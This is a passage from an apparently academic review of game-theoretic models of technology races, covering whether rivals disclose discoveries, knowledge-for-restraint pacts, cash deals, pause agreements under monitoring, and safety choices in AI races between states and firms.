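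### Why the predictions differ

The models' results differ partly because of their assumptions about how a rival can respond to the news. In Song and Zhao's model, the rival receives a complete solution and can pursue the second stage for free, so disclosure keeps it in the race. In Gill's model, the rival receives only partial help and must still pay the full cost of development, so disclosure can drive it out. In Kim and Poggi's model, the rival stays in the race either way but uses the news to choose a better path.

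In Song and Zhao's race, disclosure depends on the date because firms are unsure whether the project is possible. They become more pessimistic until they quit. A leader discloses an early discovery but hides a later one, because by then it expects its rival to quit soon. Kim and Poggi's firms know from the start that both technologies work, so they have no reason to quit. If the stake is low enough, they disclose a discovery no matter when they make it. In models where a hidden idea becomes more valuable with time, Song and Zhao's order is reversed, with secrecy first and disclosure later.

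A leader's decision to disclose also depends on how disclosure is rewarded. A fixed payment for an intermediate discovery matters less as the final prize grows, so the leader has more reason to keep the discovery secret. A licence fee grows with the prize, so it can keep disclosure attractive however large the prize is, if the prior-use defence is weak enough.

Without a court to enforce patents or licences, rival states would miss many of these rewards. A state might still disclose a discovery to make its rival quit, but this would not work in Stafford and Trager's main example, because even a laggard that is far behind keeps researching. The leader there needs another reason to disclose, such as a promise of restraint from the laggard.

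## Can a leader trade knowledge for a rival's restraint?

Firms sometimes share knowledge to keep a competitor from doing its own research. In *Deterrence by market sharing*, Gallini (1984) showed that an established firm may license its technology to a newcomer so that the newcomer has less reason to develop something better. A court can enforce that licence. Stafford and Trager asked whether rival states could make a similar bargain without a court to enforce it, with each side keeping its word only because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

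Under the technology-sharing pact, the laggard does no research. In return, the leader gives it one older unit of knowledge for each discovery the leader makes, except the one that wins the race. Any breach ends the pact permanently.

Under such a bargain, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gains the leader's knowledge, and both suffer fewer accidents. Stafford and Trager compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

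### What each side gains by cheating

In Stafford and Trager's main example, δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, λφ = 0.25 and α = 0.9. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ = 1 per period and the loser loses κ = 4. If the pact breaks down, both players research until one of them wins.

The laggard is tempted to cheat because the pact guarantees that it will lose the race. Losing lowers its payoff by 4 in every later period, a total loss of 76 when valued at the time of the breakthrough. If it races instead, its chance of winning is 35 percent when it is one unit behind and 24 percent when it is two behind. But it would also have to fund its own research and accept more accidents.

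The leader is tempted to withhold knowledge just after a discovery, when it owes the laggard a unit. Handing over that unit reduces the leader's future income by 8.55. If the leader keeps it, the race resumes with the laggard one unit further behind than before.

The pact works here only at a gap of 2, because the laggard cheats at a smaller gap and the leader at a larger one. The table, calculated by solving Stafford and Trager's equations, shows how much each player gains by keeping the pact rather than breaking it. Gains are in present value, measured in units of the cost of one period's research, and a negative number means that the player would cheat.

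| Gap | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Very large | 10.3 | −2.2 |

As the gap widens, the laggard becomes less likely to win a race, so it gains more from the pact and the leader gains less. If the pact ended, the leader would lose 11.7 at a gap of 1, 9.3 at a gap of 2 and 8.1 at a gap of 3, while the unit of knowledge it owes is always worth 8.55. The pact works only at a gap of 2, and the leader's margin there, 0.75, is less than the cost of one period's research, so a small change in any of the numbers could break the pact.

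### Why higher stakes can help

If losing the race lowers a side's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, no gap sustains the trade. The laggard would keep the pact at any gap because it has less to fear from losing, but the leader also has less to fear. At a gap of 1, the end of the pact would lower the leader's payoff by only 7.4, less than the 8.55 it gains by keeping the unit.

Higher stakes therefore help by frightening the leader. Under the pact the leader cannot lose, so κ reduces its payoff only if the race resumes. The same increase gives a close laggard a stronger reason to race, and the pact then requires a wider gap. With the other numbers unchanged, both players keep the pact in these cases:

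| Gap | Loser's cost per period (κ) at which the pact works |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 to 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.1 to 12.4 |

If κ is between 2.1 and 3.0, no pact is possible, because a gap of 1 is too narrow for the laggard and a gap of 2 is too wide for the leader. This range exists because players hold whole units of knowledge and cannot be one and a half units apart. Stafford and Trager give a similar warning about the cases in which a gap of 1 works, writing that if knowledge were continuous, the laggard might always refuse a pact when it was close enough to the leader.

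Higher stakes can make a pact easier or harder to reach, depending on how far apart the players are. Raising κ from 2 to 4 rules out a pact between players one unit apart but makes one possible between players two units apart.

### A laggard too far behind to win

In the paper's main example, the leader is more willing to share knowledge with a rival that threatens it than with one that does not. A short calculation from the paper's payoffs shows why.

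Suppose the laggard has almost no chance of winning but would resume research if the pact ended. The leader has just made a discovery and is deciding whether to withhold the unit of knowledge it owes.

If the leader withholds the unit, it earns an extra α/2 per period because it doesn't split that unit's benefit. On average, this advantage lasts only until the race ends, because by then the laggard has as many units as it would have had under the pact. A racing laggard makes a discovery with probability ν in each period, and the race lasts 25 periods on average, so the laggard would find 10 units by itself. Under the pact it would also receive 10 units, the one now due and nine more, since the leader passes on nothing after the winning discovery.

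Withholding also has a cost. The laggard's research causes accidents, which cost the leader an expected λφ per period, again until the race ends. The leader therefore compares two amounts that last equally long, and it shares only if

α/2 ≤ λφ, or α ≤ 2λφ

In the example, the limit is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Since α is 0.9, the leader would gain 0.45 per period by withholding and lose 0.25, so it cheats.

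This condition does not depend on the discount factor, the chance of a discovery or the stakes of the race. If the laggard cannot win, the leader's only reason to share is to reduce the accidents the laggard would cause. A technology with a high benefit per unit and mild accidents is therefore a poor candidate for a pact between very unequal rivals.

### How the benefit per unit changes the right gap

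Stafford and Trager distinguish two effects of the gap. In the first, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect, the players can avoid a race if one is far enough behind. This effect occurs if the benefit per unit, α, is low enough, and it can come about in two ways.

If α is very low, below about 0.33 in the example, a distant laggard gives up without any help. If α is between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant laggard would race, but the leader prefers to share to avoid the accidents. At α = 0.4, both players would keep the pact at every gap of 2 or more.

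This second range exists only if accidents do enough harm. With the other numbers in the example, λφ must be above about 0.15. Stafford and Trager add that discoveries must come quickly enough, because a distant laggard that rarely found anything would not race.

The other effect, called the Goldilocks effect, occurs when α is too high for the Hopeless Laggard effect but not so high that one player or the other would cheat at every gap. A laggard who is far behind then keeps researching, and a leader who is far ahead will not share. A pact is possible only if the gap is moderate, the stakes are high enough, the probability of a discovery is high, and the chance that any one discovery wins the race is low.

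The range of workable gaps shrinks as α rises. With the stakes of the main example, the results are:

| Benefit per unit (α) | Gaps at which both keep the pact |
|---:|---|
| 0.4 | 2 or more |
| 0.8 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 1.1 | None |

Stafford and Trager proved the Hopeless Laggard result for their model in general. The Goldilocks result rests partly on numerical computation, and its conditions are of the form "high enough" and "low enough". It shows that such cases exist, but not how common they would be among real technologies. The table above gives some reason for caution, since raising α from 0.9 to just 1.1 removes the last workable gap.

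### Cheating in secret

The basic model assumes that each player sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relaxed this assumption for one player at a time.

In the first variant, the laggard can research in secret, but an accident or open use of its discoveries reveals the research. It therefore earns nothing from its discoveries until it decides to research openly.

The pact itself makes secret research more attractive, because a laggard that keeps receiving transfers cannot fall further behind than it started, while its own discoveries can bring it closer. Suppose it starts two units behind in the main example, researches in secret until someone wins, and is not exposed by an accident. Its chance of winning is then about 36 percent, compared with 24 percent in an open race and zero if it keeps its promise.

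Stafford and Trager found that, for some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating in this way. The leader foresees this and refuses to share, so the pact fails in some cases where it would have worked with full monitoring. In other cases, the laggard does better to stay honest even though nobody can check. This happens when the breakthrough is likely to be many periods away, or when accidents are very likely or harmful. For some values, the laggard would not gain from secret research even with no risk of exposure, because it would be spending its own money while receiving the leader's knowledge for free.

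They also argue that small-scale cheating may do little harm, and may even help by persuading a reluctant laggard to join. A large secret programme would need staff and equipment that a rival would probably notice. That argument is weaker if a small group with ordinary equipment can make the important discoveries.

In the second variant, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can no longer insist on one unit per discovery. The leader instead promises one unit every K periods, and the pact ends if it misses a transfer.

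The gap now changes by chance. With ν = 0.4, a leader makes one discovery every 2.5 periods on average. The gap tends to shrink by one unit every ten periods if the leader must share every two periods, and to grow by one unit every 15 periods if it must share every three.

An honest leader can also run out of things to share. Suppose it starts two units ahead and owes the laggard one unit every two periods. If it makes no discovery in the first six periods, which happens about 5 percent of the time, it has nothing to hand over at the third transfer. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating, so the race begins.

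Despite this, Stafford and Trager's computations suggest that such a pact can work if the probability and the benefit of a discovery are both in a middle range and the breakthrough is far enough away. They add that a leader can probably hide a discovery only by not using it, since a new product would reveal it. The leader might still get closer to the breakthrough unseen, but a laggard that has joined the pact has already conceded it.

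In each variant, only one player's conduct is hidden. Neither covers the case where the leader doubts the laggard's restraint and the laggard doubts the leader's reports, which is probably the usual situation between rival states.

The laggard's ability to catch up may also change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries both stop advancing their AI but continue safety research. Neither country gives the other knowledge in exchange for pausing, though much of the laggard's progress normally comes from the leader. Either country could secretly resume advancing its AI, and the other would need time to find out and respond.

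In Gan's example, the laggard is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It needs longer than six months because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so secret research would go faster the later it began. If the laggard started two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

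The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. Gan's agreement lasts only while monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperation. In the example, it lasts 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

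These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but they bear on an important assumption in Stafford and Trager's pact, that ν never changes. Under that assumption, a pact that works in the first period works until the breakthrough. If growing computing power steadily raised an idle laggard's ν, a gap of 2 might be wide enough at first but too narrow later.

Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's model leaves out this security risk of monitoring.

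### Paying in cash

More simply, the leader could pay the laggard not to do research. Stafford and Trager studied this as a third variant and found that such deals can break down in cases where sharing knowledge works.

The problem with a cash deal is that the gap keeps growing, because the leader makes discoveries and the laggard receives none of them. The laggard becomes less dangerous, so the most the leader would pay steadily falls. If the laggard would give up anyway once it was ten units behind, the leader could stop paying at that point without starting a race.

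A laggard nine units behind can foresee that the payments will end soon, so it may do better to start racing while it still has some chance. The leader then has no reason to pay at a gap of nine either, because the deal is about to fail. The same reasoning applies at a gap of eight, and so on back to the start, so the players never make the deal.

Cash deals unravel this way most easily when the leader makes discoveries quickly. A leader one discovery away from the point where it would stop paying keeps paying for only 2.5 periods on average when ν = 0.4, but for 50 when ν = 0.02. In the slower case, the laggard may be content to keep taking the money. A knowledge-sharing pact can survive even when discoveries come quickly, because each transfer restores the gap and with it the laggard's ability to race. The pact also needs the breakthrough to be far off, so that the laggard can expect transfers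 for a long time.

Garicano and Rayo's *Relational Knowledge Transfers* describes a similar arrangement between an expert and a novice with no money. The novice can leave at any time and use what they have learned, so the expert spreads the teaching out to give them a reason to stay. Stafford and Trager's laggard likewise keeps its promise because it has yet to receive more units of knowledge. But the expert gets the novice's output during training in return, while the leader gets the laggard's restraint.

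Cash deals last longer if the threat behind them does not fade. Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models a state that can build nuclear weapons at a cost and a rival that can offer concessions to prevent this. When building is neither too expensive nor deterred by the threat of preventive war, the rival immediately offers concessions in line with the value of the weapons programme, and the state accepts. The deal holds because the state would start building if the concessions stopped. The rival in this model cannot wait for that threat to disappear, as Stafford and Trager's leader can when its lead is growing.

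Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only cash works, and their main example appears to include some. In that example, a laggard never gives up, however far behind it falls. When it is too far behind to win, its research costs the leader an average of 3.67 per period (3.42 in lost future income and 0.25 in accidents). The laggard gains only 2.17 per period after paying for research and accidents, so a payment of 3 per period would leave both better off. If the leader stopped paying, it would save 3 once but then lose an extra 0.67 in every period of the race, and those losses are worth about 7 altogether.

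Trading knowledge for restraint fails here partly because knowledge comes in large pieces. Compared with a race, the pact would save the leader money on average, with future savings worth 6.4. But each time the leader makes a discovery, it must give up 8.55 at once, which is more than those savings, so it is tempted to cheat. Smaller, more frequent transfers reduce that temptation.

The laggard could also pay the leader. At a gap of 3 in the main example, the leader would need only a little more to keep the pact. A fee of 0.25 per period from the laggard would keep the leader sharing at that gap and every wider one. At a gap of 3, the fee would cost the laggard about 2.8 in present value, much less than the 5.8 it gains from the pact. Stafford and Trager allow cash payments only from leader to laggard, so the upper limit on the gap in their main example depends partly on which payments the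 players can make. A fee from the laggard does not help at a gap of 1, because the laggard would need about 4 more to accept the pact and the leader has only about 3 to spare.

The leader could also let the laggard use a technology without learning how it works. Stafford and Trager mention access to AI through an interface that the leader controls. This would give the laggard income but would not help it resume the race, so the gap would widen as it does with cash. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a state that relies on promised benefits can end up more vulnerable if the provider withdraws them.

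### Objections to the pact

The leader continues at full speed under the pact, so the pact does little to delay the breakthrough. In the main example, a race that starts with a gap of 2 lasts 23.5 periods on average, and the pact lasts 25. The race is shorter because it moves faster whenever the players are level. The pact cuts the number of accidents by almost half, since only one player is researching. That is a large benefit if the danger is accidents along the way, but a small one if the danger is the breakthrough itself.

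*Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead allows the leader to hold back, and neither firm has to give the other anything in return for restraint. Suppose each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year when both race, and by 5 percent when both slow down to the speed at which safety improves. Slowing down together is better for both firms if racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster above 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria at intermediate risk, and restraint is the only equilibrium at high risk. A leader in Stafford and Trager's model has less reason to slow down because no accident can end its income.

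The pact also depends on a threat of permanent punishment, which both sides may prefer not to carry out. Suppose a leader two units ahead withholds a unit. Once the race has begun, both players would do better if the leader transferred the unit and they restored the pact. But if the leader expects the laggard to forgive a breach, the leader can delay every transfer by a period and earn an extra 0.45 each time. The threat works only if the laggard would rather race permanently than accept a late transfer. Stafford and Trager require racing to be an equilibrium after a breach, but this does not rule out a new agreement that both players prefer.

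Even where a pact is possible, the players may not reach it, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. A pact requires each side to expect the other to cooperate. Stafford and Trager warn that talk of an inevitable race for dominance could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Bas and Coe make a different prediction in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), which studies deals to stop a state from acquiring nuclear weapons. They conclude that states are most likely to make deals when that state's programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it. A state that expects such an offer may refuse an early deal and continue its programme to get better terms.

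This does not directly contradict the Goldilocks result, because Bas and Coe measure how close a state is to a weapon, not how far it is behind a rival that is still racing. Their model also includes military conflict, which Stafford and Trager leave for later work. But holding out for a better offer is a problem for the pact. Its terms are fixed at one unit per discovery, so a laggard in the model gains nothing by getting closer before it signs. In a real negotiation, a state might speed up its research so that it can demand more.

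With more than two players, one state's restraint may be worth little if another state takes its place in the race. Stafford and Trager reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has many members but was essentially a bargain between two groups, those with nuclear weapons and those without, though they accept that more players add complexity. Coe et al. argue that, beyond any bargain, the superpowers had to work together to coerce some states, and that they could do so only because most others complied voluntarily. A leader in a race among many states might therefore need its closest rival's help to enforce a pact with the rest.

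The players must also agree on what counts as one unit. Stafford and Trager call this question essential in practice but consider it secondary to finding out whether any bargain could work. The two questions seem hard to separate, however. In their main example, if the leader misjudged a transfer and gave two units instead of one, the gap would fall from 2 to 1 and the laggard would start racing. Dennis and colleagues warn more generally that sharing AI technology could narrow the gap enough to draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

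Finally, the model includes only the two players' payoffs, and Stafford and Trager recognise that outsiders might have different interests. For the most dangerous technologies, they write, a complete ban on some research may be better for humanity than a pact that lets the leader continue. A pact that reduces competition and delays discoveries could also do more harm than good when the technology mostly benefits outsiders.

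## Is a race better when rivals can see each other's progress and failures?

A leader that publishes a discovery shows its rival how to make it, which helps the rival advance. The leader also reveals how far ahead it is, which only helps the rival decide what to do next. A player can reveal its position without sharing technical knowledge, or the reverse. For example, a weapons test proves that a state has a working design but does not show anyone how to build it.

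Players can also share news of failures, meaning research dead ends rather than accidents. A rival who knows that an approach does not work can avoid trying it, but is otherwise no closer to a discovery.

### Knowing how strong the other side is

In *Racing to the precipice*, each team has a fixed, randomly drawn capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

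Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard would choose a level just below 0.2 and win, because a 20 percent chance of success is better than none. To prevent this, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead of 0.3, so a disaster follows 70 percent of the time. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard benefits somewhat if the leader succeeds, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

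If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. If teams do not know even their own capability, they all choose the same level. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Highest capability (μ) | No capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
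|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Whether it is safer for each team to know only its own capability or both teams' depends on how widely capabilities vary, which μ measures. When capabilities are private, the winner is careless only if both teams are weak, whereas when they are public, the winner is careless whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so private capabilities are safer when μ is large.

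Adding teams widens the difference in risk between public and private capabilities. With μ at 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 22 percent if capabilities are public. If capabilities are private, the same change lowers the chance from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

### When a small lead is not enough

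The better score always wins in that model, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the set-up, with two states in place of the teams, but let luck affect the result. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−D × lead in performance))

The decisiveness of the race, D, determines how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance if D is 1, 77 percent if D is 6 and 98 percent if D is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear.

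They found that a race in which states know nobody's capability is at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. This result has little practical use, since most states have some idea of their own strength. The comparison between private and public information about capability matters more, and its result depends on decisiveness (D). In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when D is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

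The reason is visible in what two states do when they can see each other. Solving the model's equations for an enmity of 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Leader's advantage in capability | D = 2 | D = 5 | D = 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (tied) | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 59% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 14% |

When decisiveness (D) is high, states that learn they are tied cut safety almost completely, while states that learn they are far apart mostly do not. At D = 2, even tied states take full care, because cutting safety would hardly improve their chances of winning.

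Tied states choose a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness (D) and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, reducing D from 20 to 5 raises their safety level from 0.1 to 0.4. A state that cannot see its rival raises its safety level more slowly as D falls, because it does not know whether the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to matter. The danger therefore falls faster under public information, which eventually becomes safer than keeping progress hidden.

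Even when a race is fully decisive, so that the better performer always wins, the effect of publicity depends on μ. In the main example, where μ is 1.44, the formulas from *Racing to the precipice* put the chance of disaster at about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public. If μ were 3, the chance would be 13 percent with private information and 27 percent with public information. Publicity does the most harm when a race is decisive and rivals would otherwise have expected a wide gap between them.

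Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should be open about their capabilities early in a technology's development and more careful near the end. A state could follow this advice only if it knew which stage it was in. In their model, decisiveness is fixed and known to everyone, but they warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could persuade states to cut safety when doing so would gain them little. They leave a model in which states choose what to reveal or spy on each other for later work.

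### Watching a rival over time

In both models, each player chooses only once, so it cannot promise restraint and then check whether its rival has kept a promise in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to Stafford and Trager's model, where players can make everyone better off by basing their choices on each other's behaviour.

The players can keep the pact studied by Stafford and Trager only if they know the gap between them and can see each other's conduct. In the main example, the pact works only at a gap of 2. A laggard that wrongly believed it was one unit behind would race, and a leader that wrongly believed it was three units ahead would keep its next discovery to itself.

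So the same information that leads close rivals to cut safety in a single contest can support a bargain in a longer race. But in Stafford and Trager's example, it does not do so when rivals are very close. At a gap of 1, the laggard races even when it sees everything. Players in their model cannot cut safety, and players in the single-choice models cannot punish each other later, so neither kind of model can show which effect would be stronger if both were present.

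Information also has to arrive in time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a delay before rivals see new capabilities, which reflects the gap between the systems AI companies have released and those they use internally. A state or firm that monitors only released products would therefore be judging an agreement on outdated information.

### Why firms repeat each other's dead ends

A firm that discovers a dead end has little reason to tell its competitors, who would then stop wasting time on it. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on the same risky project and can switch to a safer one. Each firm sees the other's successes, but not which project the other is working on or whether it has found a dead end.

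In an example from the drug industry, the risky project has a one-in-six chance of leading to a drug worth $1.4 billion and otherwise produces nothing. The safe project is certain to work eventually but is worth only $87 million. The stronger firm gets a result at a rate of 6.5 percent per month, and the weaker firm at 2.6 percent.

A firm that discovers the risky project is a dead end secretly switches to the safe one and works on it alone for a while, as its rival continues with the risky project. On average, the weaker firm spends 9.6 months on research that the stronger firm already knows is useless, and the stronger firm spends 11.4 months when the positions are reversed. The rival learns of the dead end early only if the first firm succeeds on the safe project, because it can then work out why the first firm switched.

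Secrecy also makes firms abandon good projects. Good and bad results arrive equally fast in this model, so a firm learns nothing from its own lack of results. But its rival's silence might mean that the rival has found a dead end and left. If the rival gets results at a monthly rate of h and has announced nothing after t months, a firm that began with a belief p₀ that the project was good now believes this with probability

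p₀ / (1 + (1 − p₀)ht)

For the weaker firm, this falls from 17 percent at the start to just under 6 percent after three years, when the firm gives up even though the project may still be good and the stronger firm may still be working on it. If firms announced dead ends, a rival's silence would mean only that it had no result yet, and both firms would continue until one of them had an answer.

With secrecy, the firms together spend 14.9 years of research on the risky project for each successful drug, at an average cost of $499 million. If they shared dead ends and worked for their joint profit, those figures would fall to 11 years and $382 million. The firms lose about 12 or 13 percent of the profit they could have made together, nearly all of it from repeating dead ends. Early switching reduces their profit only slightly, but Akcigit and Liu point out that it would matter more to patients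 because it delays new drugs.

The value of the safe project hardly affects this loss. If the project were worth only $1 more than it cost, the firms would still lose $19.3 million by hiding dead ends. A firm would gain nothing by announcing a dead end and would then have to compete for the $1, so it stays silent. If the safe project were worth no more than it cost, the firm would have no reason to hide anything.

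Because the motive for secrecy is weak, it is also cheap to overcome. Akcigit and Liu propose that a neutral body collect payments from both firms and reward whichever first reports a dead end. If the safe project is worth $1, a reward of 50 cents for the weaker firm and 20 cents for the stronger one would be enough. If it is worth $10 million, the rewards would have to be $4.7 million and $1.8 million, and the firms would recover $22 million. The weaker firm needs a larger reward because its report brings a stronger competitor into the safe project.

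The firms could not easily make this trade by themselves. A buyer cannot judge what information about a dead end is worth without learning it, and then no longer needs to pay. The neutral body would also need proof that the project had really failed, and enough information about both firms to set the rewards. Akcigit and Liu present the scheme as a test of the idea rather than a practical proposal.

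### When competition uses up the benefit

Sharing dead ends is valuable in that model partly because research is expensive. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that receive bad news about a project at no cost and only have to decide when to invest. The first to invest takes the whole prize, if there is one.

Suppose two firms are considering a project that is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing. Investing costs $70 million, so neither firm invests at first. If the project is worthless, each firm receives proof of this at a rate of 0.8 a year, so the project looks better the longer a firm goes without bad news.

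If all bad news is public, both firms are ready to invest after a little over six months, when the chance that the project is good reaches 70 percent, just enough for investing to cover its cost. Neither firm can wait for more certainty, because the other would invest first. If all bad news is private, a firm learns only from its own lack of bad news, and neither firm invests for almost 13 months. Even then, the first firm to invest has to consider that its rival may have stayed out because it knows the project is worthless, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

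The firms expect to earn nothing whether news is public or private. They learn faster when it is public, but they also invest sooner, and the chance that somebody invests in a worthless project is 43 percent whatever they disclose. Openness therefore changes only when the firms invest. If the firms could agree on when to invest, they would wait longer, and sharing bad news would increase their profits.

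The public may care when firms invest even if the firms do not. If a project with a 30 percent chance of being worthless would still benefit the public on average, disclosure is better because it leads to earlier investment. Bobtcheff and colleagues note that a planner may prefer secrecy, which delays investment, when a bad project would seriously harm the public.

Disclosure affects the firms' profits when one is more open than the other. The less open firm learns from its rival's bad news but reveals less of its own, so it becomes confident sooner. It can then wait for more certainty without much risk of preemption, and this extra patience produces a profit. If investing costs $60 million instead of $70 million and there is no discounting, the model gives these results:

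| Share of bad news disclosed by the less open firm | Share disclosed by the more open firm | Combined expected profit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | $3.3 million |
| 50% | 100% | $2.7 million |
| 0% | 100% | $6.7 million |
| Same as its rival | Same as its rival | $0 |

A rule that made both firms disclose 50 percentage points more would therefore reduce their combined profit from $3.3 million to $2.7 million. Uniform promotion of disclosure works better when the firm that comes second loses less. In this example, some promotion helps once the firm that invests too late would still get more than $10 million from a good project.

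If the subsidy is too large, both firms disclose everything, and competition again removes their profit. Bobtcheff and colleagues found that a moderate subsidy is best because it makes each firm equally likely to adopt full disclosure or none, so the two often end up with different policies. In the example, the best subsidy is about $6.7 million for a report of bad news. The researchers assume that firms publicly commit to a disclosure policy in advance, and they judge policies only by the firms' profits.

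Akcigit and Liu view openness more favourably because, in their model, sharing a dead end stops rivals from continuing costly research on it. The model by Bobtcheff and colleagues has no such research to avoid, and a faster race cancels out the benefit of learning sooner. Real projects usually involve both costly research and competition over timing, so the case for sharing bad results is stronger where experiments are expensive and weaker where rivals mainly compete over when to launch.

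### Learning from who quits

Even without announcements, a firm can learn from a rival's decision to give up. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2021) models a race between an established firm and a startup that are equally good at research. Before the race, each firm privately receives a forecast of whether the innovation is possible, and the established firm's forecast is more reliable. Each firm sees immediately if the other quits, and a firm that quits cannot return.

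Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the innovation is possible. The established firm's forecast is right 80 percent of the time, and the startup's is right 60 percent of the time. If the innovation is possible, each firm succeeds at a rate of 1 a year. Research is worth its cost as long as the chance that the innovation is possible exceeds 10 percent.

An established firm with a bad forecast quits after about five months. It would have to keep researching for about 19 months to learn the startup's forecast, and that information is not worth the extra research. The startup learns the established firm's forecast after only five months, by seeing whether that firm quits. If it does, a startup with a bad forecast quits too, while one with a good forecast continues alone for another five months and sometimes succeeds.

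In every other case the two have equal chances, so the less-informed startup wins more often overall. With these numbers the difference is small: the startup wins 23.1 percent of races and the established firm wins 22.2 percent. Awaya and Krishna proved that this is the only equilibrium outcome when the established firm is much better informed. The established firm would not gain by making its forecast slightly less reliable, because good information is still useful to it. It is at a disadvantage because it has less reason to wait and learn from its rival.

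If neither firm could see the other quit, the better-informed firm would earn more than the startup. Visible exits therefore help the firm with more to learn, which may be the laggard in a race where the leader knows the field better.

Seeing exits does not lead to the right amount of research either. If both forecasts are bad, both firms continue for about five months, but a planner who knew both forecasts would stop them after two and a half. If only the startup's forecast is good, the firms together do the right amount of research, but the research takes longer because one of them has left.

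### When openness helps

Rivals gain most from revealing their positions when they are far apart, or when progress is still so uncertain that cutting safety would bring little advantage. A general disclosure rule is harder to judge, because a government must adopt it before anyone knows what it will reveal. Under the same rule, one pair of rivals may learn that racing is pointless, while another may learn that they are almost level. In a decisive race, the nearly level pair would need an enforceable safety agreement before seeing each other's results.

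Dead ends are easier to share than progress, since a firm can report that one approach failed without revealing how close it is to success with another. Sharing them helps most when repeating experiments is expensive, firms get some reward for reporting, and the firm that comes second still gets something. But reports could reveal part of a firm's position by showing rivals which approaches it has already tried.

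Dangerous technologies raise a further problem that the models of firms leave out. Avoiding dead ends saves money and may prevent some accidents, but it also brings the breakthrough closer. If the breakthrough itself is the main danger, rivals may be safer sharing dead ends in safety research but not in the research that leads to the breakthrough.

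## How long does a racer wait before publishing or deploying?

A player that has made a discovery still has to decide when to use it. A scientist can run more tests before publishing, and a state can learn to control a new weapon before deploying it. Waiting improves the result but risks letting a rival act first.

Charles Darwin had to decide how long to wait before publishing his theory of evolution. In 1856 he learned of a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace on the origin of new species, and he was torn between publishing a short summary and finishing the full account. In 1858 Wallace sent him more work, and Darwin realised he could lose priority and settled for the summary. The Linnean Society heard both men's papers that July.

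### When to publish

Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, model two researchers deciding when to publish. Each has a breakthrough at a random time and keeps it secret while the idea matures. The idea gains value quickly at first and then more slowly, until further delay is no longer worthwhile. The first to publish gets the value of their idea at that moment, and the other gets nothing. Publication ends the race, whereas a firm that discloses an intermediate step still has to compete for the final prize.

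Each researcher lets an idea mature before publishing because neither knows whether the other has had a breakthrough. If both knew that they had made breakthroughs at the same moment, each would try to publish just before the other, so both would publish immediately, when their ideas were worth nothing.

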